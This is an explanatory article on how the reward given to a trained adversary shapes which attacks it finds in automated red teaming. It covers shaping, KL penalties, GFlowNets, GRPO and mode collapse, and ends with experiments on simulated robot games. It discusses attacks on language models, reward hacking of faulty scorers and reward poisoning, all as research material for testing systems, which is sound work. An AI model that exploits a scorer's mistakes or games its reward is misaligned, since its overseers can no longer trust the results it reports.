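# How the reward an adversary is trained on shapes the attacks it learns

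## What an adversary's reward is and how it can be changed

In machine learning, an adversary is an agent trained to make another system fail. The system under attack, called the victim, may be a robot controller, a program driving a simulated car or a language model. Engineers build adversaries mainly to test their own systems, because a program can try far more attacks than a human team and some of the failures it finds are ones a person probably wouldn't have thought to test for. People who work on language models call this automated red teaming, after the military practice of having a team play the enemy.

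Most of these adversaries learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a number called the reward. The designer chooses how to compute that number, and the adversary learns whatever raises it. If the reward depends only on success, the adversary may find one attack that works and repeat it with small variations, which researchers call mode collapse. Adding a reward for variety may lead it to find more attacks, or only more ways of wording the same one. Whether the adversary also narrows its search to favour whatever worked before is less settled than it seems.

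### One adversary and one victim

In the game You Shall Not Pass, two simulated humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches the finish line; otherwise the blocker wins. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained a blocker to beat a runner that other researchers had already trained. The runner is the victim, and the blocker is the adversary.

The game's state at each instant is where the robots are, how fast their joints are moving, and what they are touching. The adversary observes part of this state and picks an action, which here is a set of forces at its own joints. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what it observes. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward. This cycle repeats until someone wins or time runs out, and one full run is called an episode.

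Training pushes the policy towards a larger return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

The discount factor *γ*, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At *γ* = 0.99, a win a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of a win now; at *γ* = 0, nothing counts beyond the next step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an adversary that slightly distorts what the victim observes. A short-sighted adversary merely stops the victim from taking its best action at each step, while one that plans ahead can steer the victim into a trap that does far more harm.

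The adversary starts with a roughly random policy, plays many episodes, and shifts probability towards the actions that led to higher returns. It also has to explore, which means trying actions it has no reason yet to think are good. Murphy's (2024) overview *Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting trade-off between taking an action with a known high reward and trying a new one that may reveal something better. This trade-off is awkward for testing because once the adversary has an attack that wins nearly every time, a second, different attack adds almost nothing to its return, even though the tester would want to know about it.

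The same terms apply to language models. The state is the request and the text the adversary has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the episode ends when the victim has answered and something has judged the answer.

### Why a frozen victim makes the problem ordinary

Two learners in one game make a hard problem, since the best policy for each depends on what the other is doing. The difficulty goes away if the victim is frozen, that is, if it does not learn during the attack. In the two-player game the next state *s*′ depends on the present state *s*, the adversary's action *a* and the victim's action *v*. Hold the victim's policy *π* fixed, and *v* becomes a random draw whose odds depend only on *s*. Averaging over that draw gives

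*T*′(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ *π*(*v* | *s*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *v*), summed over the victim's actions *v*,

and the victim's action has vanished from the left-hand side. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard one-agent problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's own action. The runner has become part of the scenery, like friction or gravity. Gleave and colleagues could therefore use an off-the-shelf learning algorithm. They still needed learning, because their adversary had no access to the runner's internal workings and so could not write down *T*′ in advance. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves a version of this reduction for games in which the players see only part of the state, and *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) applies it where one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

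Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. This fits a robot or a car well, but it fits a chatbot less well if its maker keeps patching it. Some researchers therefore use a co-trained victim, which learns while the adversary does. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested both arrangements with language models. Tava updated the co-trained victim slightly after every second update of the adversary, so an attack that had earned a reward could stop earning it.

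### The parts of the reward

A designer can build an adversary's reward from several terms:

reward = outcome + *a* × shaping + *b* × novelty − *c* × cost

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term counts, and a weight of zero removes its term. Many adversaries use only the first term.

The outcome reward depends on the final result. In You Shall Not Pass, it arrives once, at the end of the episode, and is positive if the blocker wins and negative if it loses or ties. Researchers often define it as the victim's reward with the sign reversed, as *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) does, which makes the contest zero-sum. Tava used a simpler reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 for anything else. The adversary wrote sixteen attacks for each request that the victim ought to refuse, and the training algorithm scored each attack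 by subtracting the group's average reward from the attack's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen succeed, the average is 0.25, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes text like the successes more probable. The four successes get the same score whether they use four different ideas or repeat one. If all sixteen fail, every score is zero and the adversary learns nothing from the group.

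That last case is the problem of sparse reward. An adversary that never succeeds by chance gets no signal about how to improve. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer also rewards intermediate progress, such as slowing the runner down. Murphy gives the standard warning that a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. An adversary could similarly learn to keep slowing the runner down without ever stopping it.

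Even a three-valued reward can contain some shaping. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports giving a language-model adversary −0.2 for output containing no well-formed attack, 0 for a failed attack and +0.2 for a successful one. The adversary's reward therefore rose as much for learning the format as for going from a failed attack to a successful one.

A novelty bonus rewards states or attacks unlike those already tried. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks in reinforcement learning, uses a simple bonus of *β*/√*n*, where *n* counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state and *β* sets the size of the bonus. The bonus on the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus on the first. Counting works badly for text because two attacks are rarely identical word for word. Designers have to measure similarity instead, and the adversary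 can exploit that measure. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that adversaries could satisfy diversity terms by rewording a few strategies. Its own bonus rewards strategies not yet covered, but only when the attack succeeds, because broken text would otherwise count as novel.

The cost term limits how implausible or destructive an attack may be. Some limits are absolute. The blocker can move only its own body, and the adversary that Sun and colleagues study may alter each observation only within a fixed budget. Other limits are penalties that reduce the adversary's reward. Adaptive stress testing, a method for finding failures in autonomous systems, takes account of how likely a sequence of events is, so that the search favours failures that might really occur. For language models, the common choice is a KL penalty, which reduces the adversary's reward as its probabilities move away from those of a reference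 model, usually the one it started from. An adversary will still use a penalised attack if the outcome adds more reward than the penalty removes, whereas an absolute limit rules the attack out.

Driving is an example of why an adversary needs some limit. A simulated car that swerves into the victim at full speed causes a crash that perhaps no driver could have avoided, so the engineer learns little from it. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games partly for this reason. They note that in a cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable.

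All these terms depend on the scorer, which is the program, classifier or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. In a game, the scorer is the set of rules, and small changes to them can affect which attacks the adversary learns. In a sumo match between two humanoids, the original rules declared a tie if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed this to a win for the player left standing. Under the old rule, an adversary that made its victim topple without contact would have received the negative reward for a tie, so training would have discouraged the kind of attack they were looking for.

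With language models, the scorer is usually another model, which can be wrong. Tava used a classifier built for the purpose. In one configuration of *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the same model served as both the victim and the judge of whether it had failed, so the judge could easily have the same blind spots as the victim. An adversary can't distinguish a real success from a scorer's mistake, because both earn the same reward. Murphy classes this as reward hacking, in which the agent maximises the reward as written and produces something other than what the designer wanted.

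### Changing what it learns without touching the reward

The designer can also influence which attacks an adversary learns without changing the reward formula, by choosing which episodes it trains on. Many algorithms use replay, which means they store past episodes in a buffer and train on them again later. Drawing the successful episodes more often makes the adversary learn more from them. Tava's training involved a similar choice, and each update used at most 512 of the attacks that carried a learning signal, picked uniformly at random.

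The other choice is where episodes begin. A blocker that always starts from the opening position has to rediscover the route to a promising position every time. In a simulator, the designer can start it there instead. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) describes an agent that keeps its best episodes so far and starts new ones from states within them. This changes what the agent optimises during training, because its average return is now taken over different starting points. It doesn't change the reward for any given action, though, and the designer can still test the finished policy from the original starting position.

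Both devices can emphasize past successes, and so can a reward term that adds a bonus for attacks similar to earlier successful ones. An experimenter who adds a restart scheme and a new reward at the same time cannot tell from the result which of them changed the attacks.

### Reward poisoning is a different subject

Reward poisoning is a separate line of research that is easy to confuse with this one. In reward poisoning, an attacker tampers with the reward that the victim learns from. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot that learns from users' reactions. The chatbot compliments a malicious user, the user answers with anger, and the chatbot learns that compliments are bad. Formally, the attacker replaces the victim's reward *r* with *r* + *δ*, where *δ* has a limited size, and tries to steer the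 victim towards a policy the attacker has chosen.

Reward poisoning is algebraically similar to shaping, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a benevolent teacher could use the same framework to speed up learning. But poisoning changes the victim's reward, so it works only while the victim is learning and has no effect on a frozen victim. This section is about the adversary's own reward, which its designer sets openly.

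### How fast, which one, how many

Changing the adversary's reward may affect how soon it finds a failure, which failure it finds, and how many kinds it finds. Claims about adversarial training often conflate these effects. For example, a shaping term that halves the training time may still lead to the same failure as before. Adding a likelihood term may lead the adversary to a more ordinary failure but make the search take longer.

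Engineers who test autonomous vehicles and aircraft have distinguished some of these goals for years. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. None of these is quite the same as counting kinds of failure. If a system fails once in a thousand runs, almost always in the same way, an excellent estimate of that rate could still miss a rare second way of failing. Methods that search for individual failures are even less suited to finding different kinds. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) says they tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe.

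### Success rate and coverage

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the victim fail, as judged by the scorer. An attempt can be a single attack or a batch of them, so the same adversary can have quite different success rates. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports both the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded and the share for which at least one of eight did. If each attack had an independent 30% chance of success, the first figure would be about 30% and the second about 94%.

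Coverage is how many of the victim's distinct kinds of failure the adversary has found. To count it, someone must first sort the attacks into attack families, groups that work in the same way whatever their surface details. Here is an invented adversary at two points in its training:

- Early: 100 attempts, 20 successes, drawn from five attack families. Success rate 20%, coverage 5.
- Late: 100 attempts, 90 successes, all from one attack family. Success rate 90%, coverage 1.

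The adversary has improved enormously by the usual headline figure, but a tester would learn less about what is wrong with the victim from the finished adversary than from earlier versions. A tester who kept the early attacks still has all five families, so it matters whether a reported coverage figure describes the final policy or the whole training run.

Coverage is also much harder to measure than success, because nobody has a complete list of a victim's failures. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which generates attacks on AI agents, measures coverage by counting pairings of nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies. Its first 500 successes covered more than 95 of the 108 pairings when the attacks worked through the agent's internal state, and more than 65 when they came from the outside environment. These counts are useful, but they leave out any failure outside the chosen categories.

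Tava measures the spread of attacks, which doesn't require a fixed list. A separate model maps each attack to a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The measure is the average distance between the trained adversary's attacks on the same request, divided by the average distance before training. A value of 1 means the spread is unchanged, and 0.75 means it has fallen by a quarter. In all three of Tava's training runs, the final value was between 0.6 and 0.65, while the success rate rose steeply. Spread only approximates coverage, because it can fall when attacks change in length and stay high when an adversary keeps rewording one idea.

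## What theory predicts when the reward changes

Suppose an adversary has three attack families to choose from. Against a frozen victim, the first succeeds with probability 0.60, the second with probability 0.50 and the third with probability 0.10. The adversary's policy then comes down to three shares, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, which add up to 1 and give the fraction of attempts it spends on each family. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, its average reward is

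0.60*p*₁ + 0.50*p*₂ + 0.10*p*₃

A weighted average can't be larger than its largest entry, so the best policy spends every attempt on the first family. Unlimited training with a perfect learning algorithm would produce the same policy. A tester would want to know about all three families, but the reward has no term for covering them.

Different objectives lead to different shares. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is a success from the third family, which matters to a tester looking for rare failures.

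| Objective | First | Second | Third | Average success rate | Third family succeeds at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| KL penalty, *β* = 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04% |
| KL penalty, *β* = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 82% |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 57% |
| Crowding cost, *λ* = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.56 | 0% |
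| Crowding cost, *λ* = 1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 28% |
| Ten rounds of imitating winners | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.59 | under 0.001% |

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

A designer who adds a shaping reward usually wants faster learning and the same best attack. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of shaping that leaves the best policy as it was. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. When the adversary moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the extra reward

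*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Moving to a more promising state therefore earns something, and moving back loses it again. Over an episode that passes through *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + *γ*²[*γ*Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The *γ*Φ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the *γ*²Φ(*s*₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on down the line. After *T* steps, only *γ*ᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀) is left. In an endless episode with *γ* below 1 and bounded potentials, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing. In an episode that ends, the designer removes it by giving every final state a potential of zero. Either way,

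shaped return = original return − Φ(*s*₀)

The episode starts in *s*₀ whatever the adversary does, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) write out this sum in full in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 paper, derives the same result differently and adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

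Suppose each attack in the example takes two steps, a set-up move followed by the attack itself, and *γ* = 1. The designer assigns a potential of 0.2 to the first family's set-up state, 0.6 to the second family's, and 0 to every other state. An adversary using the second family gains 0.6 on the first step and loses it on the next, so its average return is still 0.50. The first family's average return is still 0.60 for the same reason.

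Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. In You Shall Not Pass, a designer might give a high potential to states in which the runner has almost stopped. If that potential isn't set to zero when time runs out, the blocker earns a bonus for slowing the runner, whether or not the blocker wins.

### What shaping can still change

The proof is about the best policy, which an adversary with limited training may never find. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates. In the example, the adversary starts with an estimate of 0.6 for the second family's set-up and 0.2 for the first family's. It tries the second family, succeeds about half the time and lowers that estimate to 0.50. If it always picks the family with the higher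 estimate, it will keep choosing the second, because 0.50 is still above 0.2. It would have to explore further to discover that the first family is worth 0.60. Two adversaries with the same best policy can therefore learn different attacks only because their designers guessed differently about which states were promising.

When the victim is co-trained, the best attack depends on what the victim has learned, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. Their proof works by holding the other players' policies fixed, which turns each player's problem into the one-agent problem above, where the potentials cancel. Lu, Schwartz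 and Givigi (2011) separately proved the same result for games in which the players' interests need not be opposed. But a game may have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the players reach because it changes what they explore. This influence may be permanent with a co-trained victim, whereas enough exploration removes it when the victim is frozen.

In their 2012 paper, Devlin and Kudenko also allow the potentials to change during training, as long as each state's potential is the one that applied when the agent visited it. A designer could therefore raise the potentials of states that the adversary passed through in earlier wins. This would emphasize past successes without changing the best policy, though it could still steer a short search towards familiar attacks.

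### Bonuses that move the optimum

Suppose the designer gives the same rewards of 0.2 and 0.6 for reaching the set-up states but never subtracts them later. The average returns become 0.80, 1.10 and 0.10. The second family is now the best choice, and further training will not correct that.

In Klassen's example, a cyclist loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. If the cyclist also gains 3 points for every move in the right direction, riding in circles forever scores better than arriving. Subtracting 3 points for each move in the wrong direction, as potential-based shaping would, removes the incentive to circle. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learner similarly circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

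Ng and colleagues also prove that no other added reward has the same guarantee. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof relies on an assumption about the transitions between states. A bonus without the guarantee can still be harmless in a particular game. For example, a bonus of 0.05 for the second family would leave the first ahead by 0.60 to 0.55.

Preserving the optimum may be the wrong aim for a tester, though. In the example, the optimum is a single attack family, and potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged. To get several families from a fully trained adversary, the designer has to change which behavior is optimal under the reward.

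### What a KL penalty does to the shares

The KL penalty charges the adversary for moving away from a reference model. If the reference model's shares are *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the adversary now maximises

Σ *r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ − *β* Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is each family's success rate and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one family to another can't help, so *r*ᵢ − *β* log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) must have the same value for every family. Rearranging gives

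*p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ/*β*) / *Z*

with *Z* chosen to make the shares add up to 1. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) lists the conditions behind this formula. There must be finitely many possible outputs, the reward must be bounded, and the reference model must be fixed and give every output some probability.

With equal starting shares and *β* = 0.05, the three families have weights of *e*¹², *e*¹⁰ and *e*², which give shares of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00. At *β* = 0.5, the exponents fall to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2, and the shares are about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17.

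*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because no share can reach zero. This is correct, but a share can still be too small to be useful to a tester. The third family's share, shown above as 0.00, is 0.00004 before rounding, or one attempt in 25,000. Only one in ten of those attempts succeeds, so a tester would need about 250,000 attempts to see the third family work once.

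### Does KL-regularised learning collapse by design?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the formula. They look at the ratio between two outputs, in which *Z* cancels:

*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*q*₁/*q*₂) × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*β*)

A small difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability, because the ratio of probabilities grows exponentially with the reward gap. With equal starting shares and *β* = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, the gap of 0.1 between the first two families would make the first about 10⁴³ times as likely as the second.

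Equal rewards don't help an underused family either. If the first two families both succeeded 60% of the time and the reference model used the first nine times as often as the second, the best policy would do the same for every value of *β*.

The starting model can even outweigh the success rates. Suppose the starting shares are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, so the adversary mostly uses the second family at first. At *β* = 0.05 the best shares are about 0.29, 0.71 and 0.00, even though the first family works better. At *β* = 0.02 they are 0.89, 0.11 and 0.00. The first two families have equal shares at *β* ≈ 0.035, where the difference in reward exactly offsets the second family's larger starting share. A strong KL penalty preserves the starting model's spread of attacks, which is useful only if that spread was good.

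The argument assumes that training reaches the global optimum and that the model is flexible enough to represent it. The paper's title is also stronger than its result, because GX-Chen and colleagues show that some values of *β* lead to several well-used modes. In the example, *β* = 0.5 is one such value, but it lowers the average success rate from 0.60 to 0.48.

One of their experiments suggests that the optimum only partly explains the narrowing. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up with a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training. But under the formula, two equally rewarded answers should keep their original ratio. That could explain a lean towards 1, but not the runs that settled on 2, so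 the learning process itself probably added to the narrowing.

Other researchers blame the direction in which training measures the KL divergence. The usual direction, reverse KL, averages over the model's own outputs. Forward KL averages over the outputs of the target distribution, so it becomes large if the model leaves any of them out. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL makes a model concentrate on a few modes, and proposes using an approximation to forward KL instead. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) gives the same explanation but offers a range of measures between reverse and forward KL, because a model that covers everything also puts some probability on poor outputs.

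GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast comes from cases where the model can't fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. If the model can fit the target exactly, both measures are smallest at that exact fit. Their reply holds for the three-family example, where the model can produce any set of shares.

They also claim that the type of KL penalty matters less than its strength, but the example supports this less well. They derive the best shares under a forward KL penalty as *βq*ᵢ/(*Λ* − *r*ᵢ), with *Λ* chosen to make the shares add up to 1. With equal starting shares and *β* = 0.05, this gives about 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03. The first two shares barely differ from the reverse KL result, but the third is roughly 800 times larger, which is a considerable difference for a tester interested in rare families.

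Their own remedy gives every output above a chosen quality threshold the same base reward, plus a correction that cancels the reference model's preferences among those outputs. With a threshold of 0.50 and *β* = 0.05, the first two families in the example would each get half the attempts. The third would still get almost none because it falls below the threshold.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

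A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. The three success rates add up to 1.20, so the probabilities are 0.60/1.20, 0.50/1.20 and 0.10/1.20, or about 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe a common way of training towards this target, which minimises

(log *Z* + log *p*(*y*) − log *R*(*y*))²

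for each attack *y* with reward *R*(*y*). The learner adjusts both its own probabilities and its estimate of *Z*, the sum of all the rewards. The loss is zero for every attack only when *p*(*y*) = *R*(*y*)/*Z*. This requires every reward to be positive, so designers add a small constant to rewards of zero. Training can still collapse in practice, because *Z* is hard to estimate when there are so many possible texts. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing attacks in pairs, since *Z* cancels in a ratio. The first family should come up 1.2 times as often as the second, whatever the total.

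Adding 1 to every reward changes the shares under proportional sampling to 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26 but leaves them unchanged under a KL penalty. Scorer errors also affect proportional sampling more. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers may give gibberish a score of 0.2 to 0.3. If gibberish were a fourth family with a score of 0.25, it would make up about 17% of a proportional sampler's attempts, more than twice the third family's share. With a KL penalty at *β* = 0.05 and equal starting shares, it would make up less than 0.1%.

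The target applies to individual attacks, so a family's share also depends on how many possible wordings it has. Sampling a wide variety of texts therefore doesn't guarantee wide coverage of families. If the first family had 100 equally good wordings and the other two had 10 each, proportional sampling would give the families shares of about 0.91, 0.08 and 0.02.

### Charging for crowding

A designer who can recognise the families may instead charge the adversary for using any of them too often. The adversary then maximises

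Σ [*r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ − (*λ*/2)*p*ᵢ²]

where *λ* sets the size of the charge. Using family *i* slightly more is now worth *r*ᵢ − *λp*ᵢ, which falls as the family gets more crowded. At the optimum this value is the same for every family in use, and any unused family would be worth no more than that.

At *λ* = 0.5 the best shares are 0.60, 0.40 and 0. A small increase in the first family's share is worth 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 per unit, the same as for the second, at 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The third is worth only 0.10 even when unused, so its share stays at zero. At *λ* = 1 the shares are 0.53, 0.43 and 0.03. The second family comes into use once *λ* exceeds 0.1, and the third once it exceeds 0.9. A novelty bonus of this kind can therefore look successful because two families are in substantial use, even though it excludes the rare third family entirely.

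*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that a class of penalties, including the KL penalty, protects a policy against a limited range of changes to the reward. With equal starting shares, the crowding charge amounts to another penalty in this class, one that can reduce a family's share to exactly zero. Spreading attempts across families can therefore protect against a faulty scorer as well as find more failures.

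### Repeatedly imitating winners

In the simplest form of emphasis on past successes, the adversary makes many attempts, the designer keeps the ones that succeeded, and the adversary trains to reproduce them. A family's share of the winners is its share of attempts times its success rate, so each round applies

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

If the shares start equal, the first round of imitation gives 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, which matches the proportional target exactly. Stopping there would keep the adversary fairly broad. The second round gives 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02, the fifth gives 0.71, 0.29 and 0.00, and the tenth gives 0.86, 0.14 and 0.00. After *n* rounds, each share is proportional to *r*ᵢⁿ. These are also the best shares under a KL penalty with reward log *r*ᵢ and *β* = 1/*n*, so more rounds of imitation act like a weaker penalty.

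This happens because each round's winners are less varied than its attempts, and the next round starts from those winners. It happens even though each round copies its winners faithfully. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* shows that ordinary training on examples minimises forward KL, the version of KL divergence that penalises a model for leaving out outputs found in the examples.

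Small samples increase the risk of losing an attack family by chance. If the adversary makes 16 attempts, with each attack family equally likely, there is about a 58% chance that the third family has no winning attempts in the first round. If the adversary then copied the winning attempts perfectly, it would never use that family again.

Learning from past successes does not have to narrow the search. The formula applies when the designer keeps winners in proportion to how often they occur. A designer who instead kept the same number from each family that had ever succeeded would keep the families' shares equal over any number of rounds, though someone would first have to sort the winners into families.

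### Scoring each attack against its group

Many language-model adversaries learn through group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which scores each attack against others on the same request, as Tava's training did. The score is called the advantage. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, give the formula, here without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

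advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a fraction *w* of winners in the group, each winner gets an advantage of √((1 − *w*)/*w*). With 4 winners in 16 this is +1.73, as before, but a lone winner gets +3.87 and the 15 failures get −0.26 each. Without the division by the standard deviation, a winner would get 0.75 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so the division makes a rare success count for so much more.

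This helps when success is rare for the whole group, but it doesn't especially help a rare attack family. If the third family is the only one that works on some request, its lone success gets +3.87. If six attacks in the group succeed and one of them comes from the third family, all six get +1.29.

With equal shares, the overall success rate is 0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. In a large group, the average advantage is then about +0.41 for the first family, +0.20 for the second and −0.61 for the third. The third family's occasional successes get a positive advantage, but its failures outweigh them. Once the overall success rate passes 0.50, the second family's average advantage also becomes negative, and training starts to suppress it even though its own success rate hasn't changed.

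Xu and colleagues warn that learning stalls when the attacks in a group are too similar, because their rewards no longer differ. An adversary that has settled on one attack that always works would therefore get no training signal to move it towards other attacks.

### How quickly variety disappears

Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, is a standard measure of how spread out a set of shares is. It is zero when one family has the entire share and about 1.10 when three families have equal shares.

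Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how each outcome's probability *p*ᵢ changes when a policy is trained on reward alone. They assume the policy makes a single choice among outcomes and the reward depends only on the outcome. The policy gives each outcome a score and turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Each score then rises at the rate *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the outcome's reward minus the current average. Because this rate is proportional to *p*ᵢ, outcomes that are already common get larger updates, which creates a feedback loop.

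The rate at which entropy changes follows from these dynamics:

d*H*/d*t* = −Cov(log *p*, *p* × *a*)

The covariance is taken over the adversary's own choices. Entropy falls when training raises the probability of the attack families the adversary already uses most. It can also rise, for example when an adversary starts with shares of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 and the worst family has the 0.80 share. Training then spreads its attempts out at first and narrows them only later. An early rise in variety therefore doesn't rule out a later collapse.

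The adversary can also favor a worse family for a while because that family started with a larger share. From shares of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the second family's score initially rises more than twice as fast as the first's, although the first family works better. With exact updates, the first family still takes over eventually, because the average success rate passes 0.50 as the third family fades, and the second family's advantage turns negative. Sinha and colleagues' claim that the starting values decide which outcome wins therefore doesn't hold in this example. A real training run has a finite length and learns from samples, so it may well stop before the first family takes over.

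Their claim that collapse happens regardless of KL or entropy terms is also too strong. Those terms change the objective, and the example showed that a large enough *β* gives an optimum with several well-used families.

Their proposed fix is to divide each reward by the probability of its outcome, with the update treating *p*ᵢ in the denominator as a fixed number. Otherwise, the average of *r*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ would be the sum of all the rewards, which no policy can change. With the denominator fixed, the feedback disappears and the shares settle in proportion to reward, at 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 in the example. In practice the algorithm estimates each probability by counting how often the outcome appears in a group, so for attacks it would again need a way to tell which ones belong to the same family.

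Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid with four equally good regions. Ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The modified version spread its probability across all four and cut the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid with sixteen such regions, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

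## Experiments in simulated games and robot tasks

An adversary rewarded only for winning should settle on whatever attack wins most often, however strange it looks. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries this way in four simulated games, with no shaping reward, novelty bonus or extra reward for keeping actions random. Later researchers changed this reward but mostly kept the same games, so these results are a useful baseline.

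### Winning without standing up

The victims had trained by self-play, practicing against earlier versions of the opponent, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, while the adversaries trained for 20 million.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversary never learned to stand up or block, but it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, the adversary played goalkeeper and also won from the ground.

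Lying there was not enough to beat the runner. In You Shall Not Pass, a robot that exerted no force and a robot that moved at random each won less than 1% of episodes, so the runner could cope with most unfamiliar sights, but not with the particular positions that training had found. The evidence from Kick and Defend is weaker, because the same two untrained opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time there.

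In the sumo game between humanoids, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary can't attack from the ground. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, adversaries trained on the same reward won 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than normal opponents won.

Gleave and colleagues also tested how the adversary was winning. They replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, ordinary starting position, so the runner could no longer see what its opponent was doing. This made the runner worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But the blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

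The same reward can also produce a different attack when the victim changes. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against this adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner with the same reward. The new adversary won at least as often as the old one had, but by lying where the runner would trip over it. A new kind of attack is therefore evidence about the reward only if the victim and the rules stay the same.

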